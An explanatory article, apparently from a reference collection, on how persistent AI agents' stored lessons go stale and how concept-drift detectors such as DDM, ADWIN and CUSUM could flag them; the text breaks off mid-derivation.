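# How Persistent AI Agents Should Recognize and Retire Lessons That No Longer Apply

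## Agents that carry lessons from one task to the next

A persistent AI agent is a program built around a language model that works for weeks or months, on a code base or for a particular user, and keeps notes. Some of those notes are lessons, which are rules, heuristics and procedures that the agent drew from experience for use in later tasks. For example, an agent that has worked out how to deploy a program can look up the method next time. But software changes, and so do the habits of the people who run it, so a correct lesson may be wrong a few months later. An agent that keeps following it can do worse than the same agent with no memory. Most research on how an agent could notice outdated lessons, and what should then happen to them, dates from 2025 and 2026, though researchers in some older fields encountered versions of the problem long before language models existed.

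### Why an agent forgets

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each continuation is. Using the model doesn't change its weights, the numbers set in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore calls such models stateless. Each call starts from scratch, and the model can work only from the text in its context window, the limited amount it can take in at once.

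An agent adds tools and a loop to a language model. The model's output may include a function call to run a command, open a file or search the web. The surrounding software carries out the call and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from the longer text. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on memory management for agents, describes an agent's turn as this loop.

A session is one stretch of such work, from the opening request to the close, and the agent loses its context when the session ends. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Saving the whole context and reloading it would only postpone the problem, because an agent that works for days produces more observations, command output and reasoning than a fixed context window can hold. In its documentation for Claude Code,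 its coding agent, Anthropic lists windows of 200,000 and one million tokens (a token is a few characters of text).

The software keeps lessons, facts and records between sessions in a memory store, which consists of files or a database outside the model's weights. Retrieval means selecting stored items to give the model for the current task. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an "always-on" agent by this dependence on the past. Under that definition, an agent that runs once a day and acts on its old notes is always-on, while one that runs continuously but wipes its state between requests is not.

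A model can also learn by retraining, which changes its weights, but that is a separate subject. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), another survey, distinguishes explicit experience, which people can read and edit, from implicit experience, which is stored in the model's parameters. The distinction matters for retiring lessons because, as Ding and colleagues point out, an operator can delete a row from a database but not a fact from a weight matrix. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) also uses "memory" narrowly. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, Anthropic means knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps across sessions. This excludes retraining, anything Claude picks up within a single conversation, and compaction, in which Claude summarises old turns to make room in the context window. Retiring lessons concerns this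 kind of memory, in which an agent can withdraw one item without changing the rest.

### Writing, retrieving, using and revising

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe the life of a memory store with three operations. Let $M_t$ stand for the contents of the store at time $t$. *Formation* takes what the agent has just produced, $\phi_t$ (tool output, plans, its own verdict on how things went), and picks out candidates worth keeping, $F(M_t, \phi_t)$. *Evolution* works the candidates into the store: it merges duplicates, settles conflicts and discards items of little use. *Retrieval* selects what bears on the current observation $o_t$ and the task $Q$:

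$$m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q).$$

The second formula gives the agent's next action $a_t$, where $\pi$ is its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. An old lesson and the new observation both appear as text in the context, and the model has to decide how much to trust each.

GitHub (2026) describes an example from Copilot, its coding assistant. While reviewing a pull request (a proposed change to the code), the agent finds the same version number in three files. It uses a storage tool to create a record with four fields: a subject, a fact (the three numbers must match), citations giving the file and line of each number, and a reason (integrations can fail or develop subtle bugs when the numbers differ). When an agent opens a new session on that repository, the software adds the most recent records to its prompt, with an instruction to check the cited lines before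 relying on them. If the code contradicts a record, the agent is encouraged to store a corrected version. If the code confirms the record and the record is useful, the agent stores it again, which renews its date.

In GitHub's comparison among its users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had this kind of memory and 83% when it did not. In March 2026, GitHub turned the feature on by default for individual subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

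Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever is less, at the start of every conversation, and opens the detailed notes only when it needs them. Other systems search their stored records for wording that resembles the task. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents tend to repeat the actions in retrieved records that are similar to the current task.

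The designs differ most in how they revise stored notes. Copilot deletes facts and preferences that go unused for 28 days, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*. Claude Code records when each note was written and keeps it until the user or Claude edits or deletes it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a scheduled process called dreaming, which reviews past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and tidies the notes, with or without a person's approval. All three designs still require the model to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, a difficulty Anthropic describes.

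### Facts, lessons and skills

A fact, such as "The user lives in Seattle," describes the world, and the agent reasons from it. A lesson, such as "Run the slow tests before merging," tells the agent what to do and is based on a past episode, perhaps a bug that only the slow tests caught. A skill is a procedure or piece of code that the agent can rerun unchanged, such as a deployment script. Hu and colleagues group lessons and skills as experiential memory, which an agent gains by carrying out tasks, and treat factual memory as a separate category.

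The distinction between facts and lessons matters when something changes. Anyone can check a fact, such as whether the user has moved to Portland, against the world. A lesson is harder to check because it does not look like a claim. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) give the example of "Use print() for progress messages," a line from the instruction file that a coding agent reads before it starts work on a project. The line is phrased as a command, but it records how the code looked when somebody wrote it. If the team later moves to a logging library, the line no longer describes the code, but nothing in its wording shows that.

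Recalling the wrong skill is riskier than recalling the wrong fact. As Ding and colleagues observe, a recalled fact is evidence that the model may still weigh against other evidence, whereas a recalled skill is an action, and running the wrong one has consequences outside the agent. Facts, lessons and skills can overlap, though. GitHub's record about version numbers is stored in a field labelled "fact" but works as a lesson, and an agent may turn a lesson it follows every week into a script.

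### A lesson from March, read in June

For example, a coding agent that deploys a company's web service might find in March that the default login fails. It tries an older login option, the deployment succeeds, and it writes a note in its memory store: *deploy with the old login option, because the default login fails*. Through April and May, the note keeps the agent from repeating the failed attempt. In June, the company's infrastructure team replaces the login service, and the default login works again.

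The next request to deploy starts a new session. The agent's context contains the request, the note, perhaps the note's date, and any files and command output the agent fetches. It does not contain the error message from March, only the agent's own sentence about it. Nobody has mentioned the new service, because another team made the change in another system between the two sessions. The agent also does not know how the default login would behave today, and it will not find out as long as it follows the note.

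If the new service still accepts the old option, the deployment succeeds and the note seems correct again. If the service rejects the option, the agent gets an error that could also come from an expired password or a network fault. The note's date is weak evidence that it is outdated, since plenty of notes from March are still right. A rule that deletes notes left unused for 28 days would not remove this one, because the agent uses it at every deployment.

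The note does have one merit, since it gives a reason that the agent could test: "because the default login fails." Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of instruction files in 1,867 GitHub repositories and found that 0.9% of them recorded why someone had added them.

The agent may follow the note even after it comes across the change, for example in a configuration file that names the new service. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention while all the existing code used another, and had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI add a feature to each. When nothing settled which source took precedence, 90.1% of the agents' choices (649 of 720) followed the outdated file. Xu and Wu attribute this to the software giving the model the file as an instruction and the code as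 the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text planted in a web page cannot take over the agent. Xu and Wu switched off the notes that Claude Code writes for itself in these runs, so their figure applies to an agent's own lessons only to the extent that the software delivers those lessons with similar authority.

Outdated instructions also persist in well-kept projects. According to Xu and Wu's reconstruction, a skill file at the software company Supabase kept directing agents to version 18 of React, a library for building web pages, for 13 days after the company moved its dashboard to version 19. Software built around a model can become outdated too. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so the engineers added context resets. The article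 warns that such assumptions about what a model cannot do "can go stale as models improve".

### More work on keeping than on giving up

Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works by the stages of a memory's life each one covers. A work can count under several stages.

| Stage | Works (of 435) |
|---|---|
| Retrieve | 269 |
| Write | 200 |
| Act on what was retrieved | 141 |
| Organize | 128 |
| Update | 127 |
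| Audit how a record was used | 88 |
| Validate before trusting | 87 |
| Observe | 68 |
| Forget | 66 |
| Roll back decisions that a bad record caused | 27 |

Most rounds of the search looked for work on deletion, rollback and permissions, which are underrepresented in the table, so the true imbalance may well be larger. A second coder labelled 236 of the works blind and agreed with the first at 0.82 on the stages. Ding and colleagues still call the counts scoping estimates, not a census. The field is also changing, with the share of each year's works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rising from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

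The 27 at the bottom of the table makes the situation look worse than it is for lessons. Rollback means undoing what an agent did because of a bad record. Retirement means any step that stops a lesson from guiding action, which is less demanding, and much of the work on updating is relevant to it. But Ding and colleagues found that updating mostly corrects one record and leaves unchanged whatever the agent derived from it, and that forgetting mostly means decay, where old records lose weight and surface less often but remain in the store. They also consider a reasonable justification for the gap, that most of what agents store is disposable and easily overwritten. They accept it for short-lived state but reject it for durable preferences, credentials and learned policies, which continue to affect what an agent does across sessions.

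Practice, like research, favors adding instructions over removing them. In Chakrabarti's repositories, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's life, and the fitted model implies that 74.5% of instructions are never individually deleted. Two thirds of the instructions that did disappear went in wholesale rewrites, after which the files began to grow again. The chance of deletion fell with age, even though older instructions had had more time to become outdated. Chakrabarti's explanation is that adding a line is always easy, while removing one safely requires knowing why it is there, and maintainers soon lose track of that.

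Researchers in three older fields have spent decades on the neglected half of the problem, recognizing and retiring old lessons. Concept-drift detection, from statistics and machine learning, provides tests that use a stream of results to tell whether the right response to a situation has changed or a run of failures is due to chance. Belief revision, from logic and philosophy, addresses which other beliefs to give up, and which to keep, when a new fact contradicts something already accepted. Case-base maintenance was developed for programs that solve new problems by adapting stored solutions, and it offers ways to judge which stored cases a program can delete without losing the ability to solve problems it could solve before.

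## What makes a lesson stale rather than mistaken or misapplied

A lesson is stale if it was sound when the agent wrote it, an applicability condition has since changed, and following it now gives a worse result than some available alternative. A lesson is sound if following it gives at least as good a result as anything else the agent could do. An applicability condition is a fact about the world that must hold for the lesson to be good advice.

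The note from March said to *deploy with the old login option, because the default login fails*. That was correct if the default login was broken in March. But if the default login failed only because the agent's password had expired that morning, and the old option worked because it used a separate saved key, the note was already wrong when the agent wrote it, before the new login service arrived in June.

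The company's systems change every day, but hardly any of those changes affect the note. The note depends on the default login failing, which it states, and on the service accepting the old option, which it leaves out. The June replacement makes the first fact false and may make the second false too.

The note is stale if the new service rejects the old option, because following the note then makes the deployment fail. If the service accepts the old option at no extra cost, the note is not stale yet, because its advice still works as well as any other even though the reason for it is out of date. *When Memory Lies* (2026), a study of agents that remember a map, uses the same criterion. It counts an entry for a square on the map as stale only if the square has changed from safe to dangerous or from dangerous to safe.

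An outdated lesson can be harmless. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave a small language model a shopping procedure (find the cheapest acceptable item in each category and add up the prices) and then set tasks that the procedure didn't fit. In one task, a discount on a particular pair of items made the best total $7, but following the procedure would give $8. The model answered $7 with or without the procedure in its context. Across 32 runs covering four kinds of mismatch, Cao found none of the errors that following the procedure would cause. But every prompt contained all the facts the model needed, which is rare in real tasks.

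The harm can be severe when the agent won't notice a change unless it checks the facts. In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) had agents repeat each task six times in a set of simulated apps and silently edited the databases after the third attempt. A friend's phone number might pass to a stranger, who would then receive the agent's next repayment. The databases stayed the same in a parallel copy of each task, to separate the effect of the change from the difficulty of the task. Agents that reused their notes succeeded 83.4% of the time without a change and 18.4% after one, while agents with no memory succeeded 68.9% of the time after the change. Success would probably fall less for agents that reused lessons, because these notes stored specific answers and the edits targeted the records those answers came from.

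### Concept drift

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change concept drift. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, gave an early account of it, and Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, put the definition in its usual form. Let $x$ be a situation and $y$ the right response to it, and let $p_t(x,y)$ be the probability of meeting that pair at time $t$. Drift has occurred between $t_0$ and $t_1$ if

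$$\exists x:\; p_{t_0}(x,y) \neq p_{t_1}(x,y).$$

The joint distribution $p_t(x,y) = p_t(x)\,p_t(y\mid x)$ can change through either factor. In real drift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes, so the same situation now calls for a different response. In virtual drift, only $p(x)$ changes, so the agent meets a different mix of situations, but each still calls for the same response. Gama and colleagues illustrate this with a reader who follows property news to find a home. If the news site changes its editor, the articles read differently but the same ones are still relevant, which is virtual drift. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, articles about holiday homes become the relevant ones, which is real drift.

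According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), some authors reserve "concept drift" for real drift. Staleness requires real drift, because a sound lesson becomes bad advice only if the right response to its situation changes. In the deployment example, $x$ is a request to deploy the web service, $y$ is the login to use, and the right $y$ changes in June.

Virtual drift can still make a lesson start to fail. If the company begins asking the agent to deploy a mobile backend as well, a note worded for all deployments will come up in cases the agent hadn't seen when it wrote the note. If the note fails in those cases, it was too broad from the start. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls this kind of change expansionary virtual drift.

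Widmer and Kubat trace real drift to a hidden context, something that affects the right response but that the learner can't observe. They describe a program that learned when to move work off overloaded computers. It could see only the lengths of the queues, while what counted as overloaded depended on the kind of work the machines were doing. If $c$ is the hidden context, then

$$p_t(y\mid x)=\sum_c p_t(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c).$$

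The right response in each context, $p(y\mid x,c)$, may never change. The left-hand side drifts because the context changes. For the deployment note, $c$ is the version of the login service. If the agent had recorded the version in the note, the situation in June would have been one the note didn't cover, and the note would still be true. So whether a change counts as real or virtual drift depends partly on what the agent writes down.

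Drift also differs in speed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines the width of a drift as the distance between the point where it starts and the point where it is complete. Sudden drift has zero width, as when the infrastructure team switches every server to the new login service overnight. In gradual drift the old and new states coexist for a while. Widmer and Kubat model this with a weight $\alpha(t)$ that falls from 1 to 0:

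$$p_t(y\mid x)=\alpha(t)\,p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)+(1-\alpha(t))\,p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x).$$

If the team moves the servers over one at a time, the note may be right for nine deployments in ten at first and for one in ten a month later, so it doesn't go stale on any single day. Incremental drift passes through intermediate states instead. For example, a two-minute limit on a test run gets a little worse each week as the test suite grows. A one-off deviation, such as a login that fails during a network fault, isn't drift, and Gama and colleagues point out that the learner shouldn't adapt to it.

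In recurring drift, an earlier state comes back. Widmer and Kubat give the four seasons as an example, but *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) counts only unforeseeable change as drift and treats summer heat as part of the concept. The disagreement is mostly about whether the learner knows the date. An agent usually does, so a lesson about an annual December code freeze should include the month. Otherwise the agent would have to retire the lesson each January and relearn it each December.

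### Six explanations for a failing lesson

Staleness is one of six explanations that can look alike from outside, and each needs a different remedy.

| Diagnosis | In the deployment example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | The default login failed in March, but the new service accepts it and rejects the old option | Retire the note or replace it |
| Wrong from the start | The default login was fine in March, and an expired password caused the failure | Delete the note and recheck anything the agent derived from it |
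| Overgeneralized | Only the web service needs the old option, but the note covers every deployment | Narrow the note by adding the missing condition |
| Sound but misapplied | The note names the web service, and the agent follows it for the mobile backend | Keep the note and fix retrieval or the agent's use of it |
| Sound but bettered | The old option still works, but a new tool deploys faster | Prefer the new tool and keep the note as a fallback |
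| Suspended | The security team blocks the old option for a week's audit | Switch the note off until the audit ends |

A suspended lesson counts as stale for as long as the audit lasts, but deleting it would be wasteful because the agent has good reason to expect the old condition to return. A bettered lesson is the hardest of the six to notice, because nothing it depends on has changed and its results don't get worse. The agent discovers the better alternative only by trying it or reading about it.

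Memory causes many failures even when no lesson is stale. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, collected 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its runs without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one, found the step where they diverged and assigned a cause. It traced 70 failures to a wrong lesson, 41 to a valid lesson used outside its scope and 45 to a lesson that the agent misused. In another 28, the agent followed a valid lesson although its memory held a better one. The benchmarks didn't change after the lessons were written, so none of these lessons could have gone stale.

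The other 171 failures had no visible link to memory. Agents' results vary from run to run, and when Lee and colleagues reran their agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. One failure after following a lesson is therefore weak evidence against the lesson.

The mix of causes also depended on how the agent made its lessons. ExpeL, which keeps a list of free-form rules, accounted for 101 of the failures, and 31 of those came from wrong rules. Under one of these rules, a household task was finished once an object sat beside a lit lamp, although the run that produced the rule contradicted it. Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts workflows from successful runs, accounted for 68 failures. Only two of those came from wrong workflows, while 24 came from valid ones that the agent misused or applied out of scope.

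Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, offer a way to pick out overgeneralized lessons. They run the agent on a group of $n$ tasks with and without the lesson in its memory and average the change in score:

$$\text{effect of the lesson}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(s_i^{\text{with}}-s_i^{\text{without}}\bigr).$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on task $i$. Many lessons raised the score on tasks like the one they came from but lowered it on tasks that only looked similar. Broad, underspecified lessons caused more of this harm than specific ones. Some of the harmful lessons contained a valid rule, so they had a benefit that a simply wrong lesson would lack, and narrowing their scope kept that benefit while reducing the harm.

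Narrowing a lesson doesn't help when the agent has misapplied it. If the note already specifies the web service and the agent applies it to the mobile backend anyway, the agent has ignored that condition.

### Lessons that rewriting makes faulty

A lesson can be wrong from the start even if the agent drew it from correct examples. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that turn finished tasks into written lessons and keep revising those lessons as more tasks arrive. The tasks included household chores and science experiments in text-based worlds, online shopping, everyday app use, and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few colored grids and applies it to a new one.

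The clearest test used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. The model received the puzzles again with correct solutions, updated its lessons after each one, and was tested on the same puzzles. By the tenth round it solved only 52.6% of them. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing them.

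The paper's abstract reports that GPT-5.4 failed 54% of the puzzles. That seems to be a mistake, since the main text reports that it still solved 54% and failed 46%. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026), which discusses the experiment, also gives 52.6% as the accuracy.

The drop also appeared on a wider set of 33 puzzles. GPT-5.4 solved all 33 at least once in ten attempts without memory, 22 after one pass of updating, and 20 after ten passes. In other settings, the lessons helped at first and hurt later. On the shopping tasks, an agent succeeded 20% of the time with no memory, 64% with workflows from eight examples, and 20% with workflows from 128 examples.

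Stronger models that managed their own memory files showed the same rise and fall. GPT-5.5 scored 78% on the puzzles without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above its no-memory baseline.

Zhang and colleagues identify three errors the model makes when writing lessons. It merges tasks that have little in common, drops the conditions under which a lesson applies, and, when given only a narrow range of tasks, describes the examples instead of the method. Zhang's project page of the same title shows some of the resulting lessons. One recommended a lighter, a fire or an oven for changing the state of a substance, though many such tasks call for cooling. Another, about recoloring the largest object in a grid, first gave size as the property to compare, but by round 50 it mentioned only a "numeric attribute,"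 which does not specify what to measure.

To find out which part of the process did the damage, they restricted what the model could do while updating.

| What the model could do | Accuracy on the puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
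| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that leaving earlier lessons visible does more harm than rewriting lessons in place, which they call the most damaging single step. Forbidding rewrites gained 6.8 points, and also hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20. Letting the model delete lessons helped too, which is encouraging for retiring them.

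The puzzles never changed, so none of these lessons was stale. But to an operator the problem would look much like staleness, because the agent does well with its memory for a while and then gets worse. The remedy is different because new experience won't fix the lessons if the model keeps rewriting them the same way, but the raw records, or an earlier version of the lesson, may still be good.

### When two diagnoses fit the same failures

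Suppose the company adds its mobile backend in June, and the agent deploys it four times with the old login option because its note covers all deployments. All four attempts fail. Nobody deploys the web service during those weeks.

The note may be stale because the new login service rejects the old option everywhere. Or it may be overgeneralized, because the mobile backend never accepted the old option while the web service still needs it. The four failures fit both explanations, and more failures on the same backend wouldn't distinguish them. If the agent retires an overgeneralized note, its next deployment of the web service will run into the broken default login again. If it narrows a stale note to the web service, it keeps an instruction that no longer works.

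A trial deployment of the web service with the old option would settle the question. If the trial succeeds, the agent should narrow the note. If it fails and the agent can rule out a temporary fault, something has changed since May and the agent should retire the note. The useful evidence comes from a situation where the lesson used to work, and the agent has stopped checking there.

### Why relevance, recency and confidence mislead

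Retrieval ranks a lesson by how well it matches the situation $x$, which doesn't show whether the response is still right. A stale lesson and its replacement describe the same situation, so they match it about equally well. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), search methods that ignored validity returned outdated values on 78% to 80% of queries, though the test store contained far more revised facts than a typical one would. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of outdated retrieval, therefore uses the source of the data to label what is current, never a retrieval score.

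Frequent use is no better as a sign of whether a memory is stale. *Staleness* (2026), an audit of one agent's own store, found possible signs of staleness in 79 of 291 memories. The most frequently retrieved memory, with 134 lookups, pointed to a file path that no longer existed after the agent moved to another machine. The audit flagged 39% of the memories that described a particular state of affairs and 17% of those that described recurring patterns, which are closer to lessons.

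Recency has a different weakness, because an agent can see an old statement again after the fact has changed. Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, tested a memory system on 130 changes taken from software fixes, each of which replaced an old value with a new one. The system retired the old value when the new one arrived and answered 98.5% of questions correctly. Yadav then showed it the old statements again, as might happen when an agent opens an old document, and accuracy fell to 10.8% because the system treated the repeated statements as new changes.

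A rule against reviving retired values brought accuracy back to 97.7%, but it gives the wrong answer whenever a team really does return to an earlier value. Yadav proves that no fixed rule can handle both a reread document and a real reversal correctly from the values and their order alone, because both produce the sequence A, B, A but need opposite answers. Even with a better model, the agent would need evidence of the change itself, such as an entry in the project's change history.

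Neither confident wording nor the model's own confidence is a reliable sign of whether a lesson is stale. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, conversations in which somebody mentioned that Alice was an administrator. Alice later lost the role in a session that the agent never saw. Both products kept a flat statement that Alice had been promoted. In a small test of 16 requests, an agent relying on that statement wrongly granted 69% with one product and 75% with the other. When the conversation included the correction, the agent granted none.

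Wording strongly affected what agents did. In a separate test with five models, agents wrongly granted 81% of requests when given the false statement that Alice's clearance was "admin", but adding "probably" cut that to between 0% and 40%. The agents were responding to a tone that the memory software may have introduced. That tone stays the same when the facts change, so a sentence written in March still sounds as certain in June, even if it is no longer true.

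Research reviewed in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence tracks its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore uses stated confidence alongside recency, source and consistency with other records to estimate the chance that a stored claim is wrong.

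## Telling from results that a lesson has stopped working

The simplest evidence about a lesson is how often tasks succeed when the agent follows it. If the lesson is stale, those tasks should fail more often than they used to. But agents also fail at random, so a detector needs a threshold for when failures are too frequent to be explained by chance.

Detectors have two drawbacks. One is detection delay, the number of times the lesson is used after it goes stale but before the alarm. The other is false alarms, which lead to false retirement if the agent acts on them. The three detectors below assume that the agent learns the result soon after each use and that only one lesson was involved, which is often untrue.

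### DDM: comparing the failure rate with its best value

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method, or DDM. After $i$ uses, let $p_i$ be the share that failed. If the true failure rate is constant, $p_i$ has a standard deviation of about

$$s_i=\sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}.$$

DDM stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when $p_i+s_i$ was lowest. It then compares each new result with that best moment:

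$$\text{warning: } p_i+s_i\ge p_{\min}+2s_{\min},\qquad \text{alarm: } p_i+s_i\ge p_{\min}+3s_{\min}.$$

If the failure rate falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as false. If the alarm follows, the program relearns using only the examples that arrived since the warning. An agent could likewise write the replacement lesson using only its runs since the warning.

Suppose a lesson has failed 10 times in 100 uses and this is its best record so far. Then $p_{\min}$ is 0.10 and $s_{\min}$ is 0.03, so the warning threshold is 0.16 and the alarm threshold is 0.19. If half of its uses fail from then on, the warning comes after about 8 more uses and the alarm after about 17.

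A longer history makes DDM slower, because $p_i$ averages over all of the lesson's uses. After 1,000 uses with the same failure rate, the alarm would take about 49 uses. DDM also relies on an approximation that needs more than 30 results, or seven months of weekly use. If a lesson has never failed, $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ are both zero, so a single failure sets off the alarm.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on much longer records than most lessons will have, with 1,000 examples between changes in their artificial data streams. On one of these streams, DDM cut a decision tree's final error rate from 26.5% to 1.6%. On Australian electricity prices, it cut the error for the last day from 18.7% with training on all past data to 10.4%. It raised no alarm on census data from a single point in time, where nothing should have changed.

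A later variant, EDDM, measures the average number of examples between errors and raises an alarm when that number falls far enough. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), its designers intended it to detect gradual changes better.

### ADWIN: comparing older and newer results

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing*, avoid the lifetime average. Their method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it at different points into an older part with $n_0$ results and a newer part with $n_1$. It discards the older part if the two success rates, $\hat\mu_0$ and $\hat\mu_1$, differ by too much:

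$$|\hat\mu_0-\hat\mu_1|\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}},\qquad n=n_0+n_1.$$

The operator chooses $\delta$, which limits the chance of a false cut at any one step while the success rate is constant. The window grows while the success rate is steady and shrinks after it changes, so the results left in the window give an estimate of the current rate.

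ADWIN doesn't require an estimate of how often the lesson used to succeed or how far success might fall, but this makes it slow. If 90% of 100 older uses succeeded and half of the newer uses fail, then with $\delta=0.05$ ADWIN needs about 42 newer uses before it discards the older results. That delay would be acceptable for a lesson the agent follows many times a day.

### CUSUM: adding up the evidence

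CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is faster, but the operator has to specify what a stale lesson's results would look like. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability of result $x$ while the lesson is sound, and $p_1(x)$ its probability once the lesson is stale. CUSUM starts at $S_0=0$ and updates after each use:

$$S_n=\max\left(0,\ S_{n-1}+\ln\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}\right).$$

The logarithm is positive for results more likely under a stale lesson and negative for results more likely under a sound one. The total, $S_n$, never falls below zero, because otherwise a year of successes could push it so low that new failures would first have to bring it back up to zero. The alarm sounds when $S_n$ reaches a threshold $h$.

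Suppose a sound lesson succeeds 90% of the time and a stale one 50%. Each failure adds $\ln(0.5/0.1)\approx 1.61$ to the total, and each success adds $\ln(0.5/0.9)\approx -0.59$, which lowers it.

The operator sets the threshold by deciding how rare false alarms should be. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that, for CUSUM with threshold $h$, the mean number of uses before a false alarm is at least $e^h$. A threshold of $\ln 1000\approx 6.91$ therefore gives an average of at least 1,000 uses before a false alarm.

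Once the lesson is stale, the total rises on average by

$$D=0.5\times 1.61-0.5\times 0.59\approx 0.51$$

per use. This number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easy it is to tell the new results from the old. For high thresholds, *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the mean delay as approximately $h/D$, which here is $6.91/0.51$, or about 14 uses. For a lesson that the agent uses weekly, that is three months. The agent would fail about seven times during those months, compared with once or twice if the lesson were still sound. If the stale lesson failed every time, five straight failures would be enough.

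A better calculation can't reduce the delay much below 14. No detector has the shortest average delay for every possible moment of change, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work. In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971), Lorden therefore judged detectors by their worst-case average delay. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains that, by this standard, CUSUM is the best possible detector for any given spacing of false alarms. That result assumes the operator knows both success rates, but a real operator has to guess them. To retire a weekly lesson much sooner, the agent has to get more results, accept more false alarms or use some other kind of evidence.

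### How many false alarms a faster detector costs

The table applies the same formulas to three thresholds. The last column is for an agent that has 100 sound lessons in its memory store and uses each one once a week.

| Threshold | Mean uses between false alarms, at least | Mean delay when success falls from 90% to 50% | False alarms a year in the store, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln 50 | 50 | 8 uses | 104 |
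| ln 1,000 | 1,000 | 14 uses | 5 |
| ln 10,000 | 10,000 | 18 uses | 1 every two years |

Raising the threshold from ln 50 to ln 1,000 delays detection by six weeks and prevents about 100 false alarms a year. That seems worthwhile for a lesson about formatting, but it may not be for a lesson about where to send payments, because six more payments could go to the wrong account. The threshold should depend on how harmful a wrong action is compared with an unnecessary check.

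The delay depends more on the size of the change than on the threshold. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that faint changes take longer to detect than strong ones. If success falls only from 90% to 80%, then $D$ is about 0.044 and the formula gives a delay of 156 uses, or three years of weekly use. But a lesson that still works 80% of the time does less harm while it remains in use.

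*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, reports that late alarms and false alarms both leave a program unable to follow the new situation. Many detectors therefore have a warning level that is reached before the alarm. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), for example, starts collecting new data at this level. An agent could respond to a warning by running a quick test of the lesson, and retire it only on stronger evidence.

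### Lessons that the agent rarely uses

An agent might use a lesson about the annual budget four times a year, so 14 uses would take three and a half years.

One remedy is to pool the results of related lessons. If ten lessons depend on the login service and the agent uses each once a week, together they produce ten results a week. When a new login service breaks all ten, CUSUM still needs about 14 results, but they arrive in about a week and a half.

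Pooling can miss a stale lesson when only one of the ten has gone stale. The pool's success rate then falls only from 90% to 86%. At that rate, the score of a CUSUM tuned to detect a fall to 50% still drops more from successes than it rises from failures, so the stale lesson can go undetected for years. If an alarm comes, it doesn't identify the faulty lesson, and retiring the whole pool would discard nine sound ones. Pooling works best for lessons that depend on the same condition, since a change in that condition affects them together.

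Another remedy is to start from an estimate of how often lessons of this kind go stale. Karunamuni and Zhang, in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, describe Shiryayev's method, which gives the moment of change a geometric prior. That means the lesson has the same chance $\rho$ of going stale between any two uses. The method raises an alarm when the probability that the change has already happened passes a fixed level. If $O_n$ is the odds that the lesson is stale after $n$ uses, Bayes' rule gives

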